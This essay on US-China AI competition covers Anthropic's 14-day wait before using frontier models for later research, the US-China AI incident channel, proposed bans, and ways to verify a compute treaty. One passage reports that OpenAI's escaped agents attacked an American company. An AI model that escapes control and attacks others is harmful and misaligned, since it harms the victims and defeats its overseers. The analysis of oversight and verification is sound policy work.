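Anthropic's own speed limit is the best evidence that competition weakens safety measures. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and says it may lengthen it, so caution about an untested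 rule could also partly explain the gap.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, like slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If recursive self-improvement took six more generations of models to reach dangerous levels, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei's recommended waits would add up to between 360 and 540 days, about the year or more that he says would make a real difference.

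Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had left a lot of security work undone while working at full speed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024, and relay a report that the company had broken a promise to give the team's research 20% of the computing power it had secured. Competition is a plausible explanation, since chips used for alignment research can't be used to train the next product at the same time, but internal disagreements could have had the same result.

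Competition can improve safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. He also points out that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House accord recommended similar steps. But he admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to better safety and one to superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks they are, the safety gains don't justify drawing rivals into the race to superintelligence.

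Outsiders know less about safety work inside Chinese laboratories than inside American ones. Amodei asserts that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, but the worst publicly known incident of 2026 happened at OpenAI. Competition more clearly affects how Chinese laboratories release their models. Some publish their weights to win customers, and they can't withdraw those weights later if a model proves dangerous.

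At least one Chinese company has made a model less capable for the sake of safety. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and chips could train the missing knowledge back in.

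### What the two governments have agreed

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) states that he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start official talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

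Xi visited the United States in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh. It states that the two sides would set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American account matches on the main points, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's list doesn't mention this agreement and refers only to AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to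 mean AI in general.

The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree to slow down. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked an American company. If they had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing might have taken it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But Chinese officials would have had to believe the explanation, and a government that had launched a cyberattack could offer the same explanation.

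The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks contained no such agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

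These statements are compatible, but they commit neither side to anything the other could check. The two governments have begun to discuss the size of the risk without changing what either gains by racing. Trust between them also remains low. Before the September visit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). If Chinese officials think the same, they may see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

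### Proposed bans and pauses

Some campaigners and politicians want to slow, pause, or ban advanced AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, which has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. An American ban would stop the race among American companies but couldn't bind Chinese ones.

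The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler deal with China that would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each side can build. It argues that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on huge additions of capacity, so even a crude limit would cause a significant delay.

The limit would be hard to set. China would probably reject a freeze at current levels, because it would lock in an American advantage of roughly seven to one in AI compute. If both sides could add the same number of gigawatts, the United States would still gain more computing power, because its chips do more work per unit of electricity. A limit on new buildings also wouldn't stop a laboratory from moving chips it already has from serving customers to research.

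### How each side could check the other

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong. Chips are easier to count because few companies make the best ones and large data centers are hard to hide. Inspectors could check an agreement in stages:

1. **Count the chips.** Each country declares its chips and data centers. The other compares the list with sales records, customs data, electricity use and satellite images.
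2. **Confirm where they are.** Inspectors visit a random sample of sites and check serial numbers, or the chips themselves report their approximate location.
3. **Check what they are doing.** Operators keep records of each training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors rerun a randomly chosen part and see whether they get the same result.
4. **Check how the laboratory uses its models.** Evaluators inside the company watch for forbidden work, such as using a new model for AI research before a waiting period ends.

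Estimates from satellite images, like Cottier and Bye's for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, can reveal a giant new site. But the top of Cottier and Bye's range is almost four times the bottom, so such an estimate couldn't show whether Huawei was keeping to a treaty limit. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is even wider, so inspectors wouldn't know how many undeclared chips to look for.

Nobody has shown that the later stages would work between rival governments. Inspectors would need the model and its data to rerun part of a training run, and the laboratory would want to keep both secret. Training is also difficult to tell apart from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks. From outside, a data center that trains a coding agent could look much like one that serves programmers. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day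 wait would be even harder to check, because the same agent might be writing code for a customer or for its own successor.

Good but imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement even between governments that don't trust each other and think the danger is small. With the lower risks in the example, a government gets 7 by cheating on an agreement and 4 by keeping it. If inspectors catch the cheating early, the rival starts racing too and the cheat gets only 3. If the chance of being caught early is *d*, cheating yields 7 − 4*d* on average, which is less than 4 once *d* exceeds 75%. Inspections would be much less of a deterrent if they caught the cheat only after it had built up a lead.

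Embedded evaluators have had the most realistic trial so far, in METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR in and had good reason to cooperate, but it still kept much of the key evidence from the public. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory, or an American inspector in a Chinese one, would probably see less than METR did, because anyone who learned enough to verify the research could also take its main ideas home.
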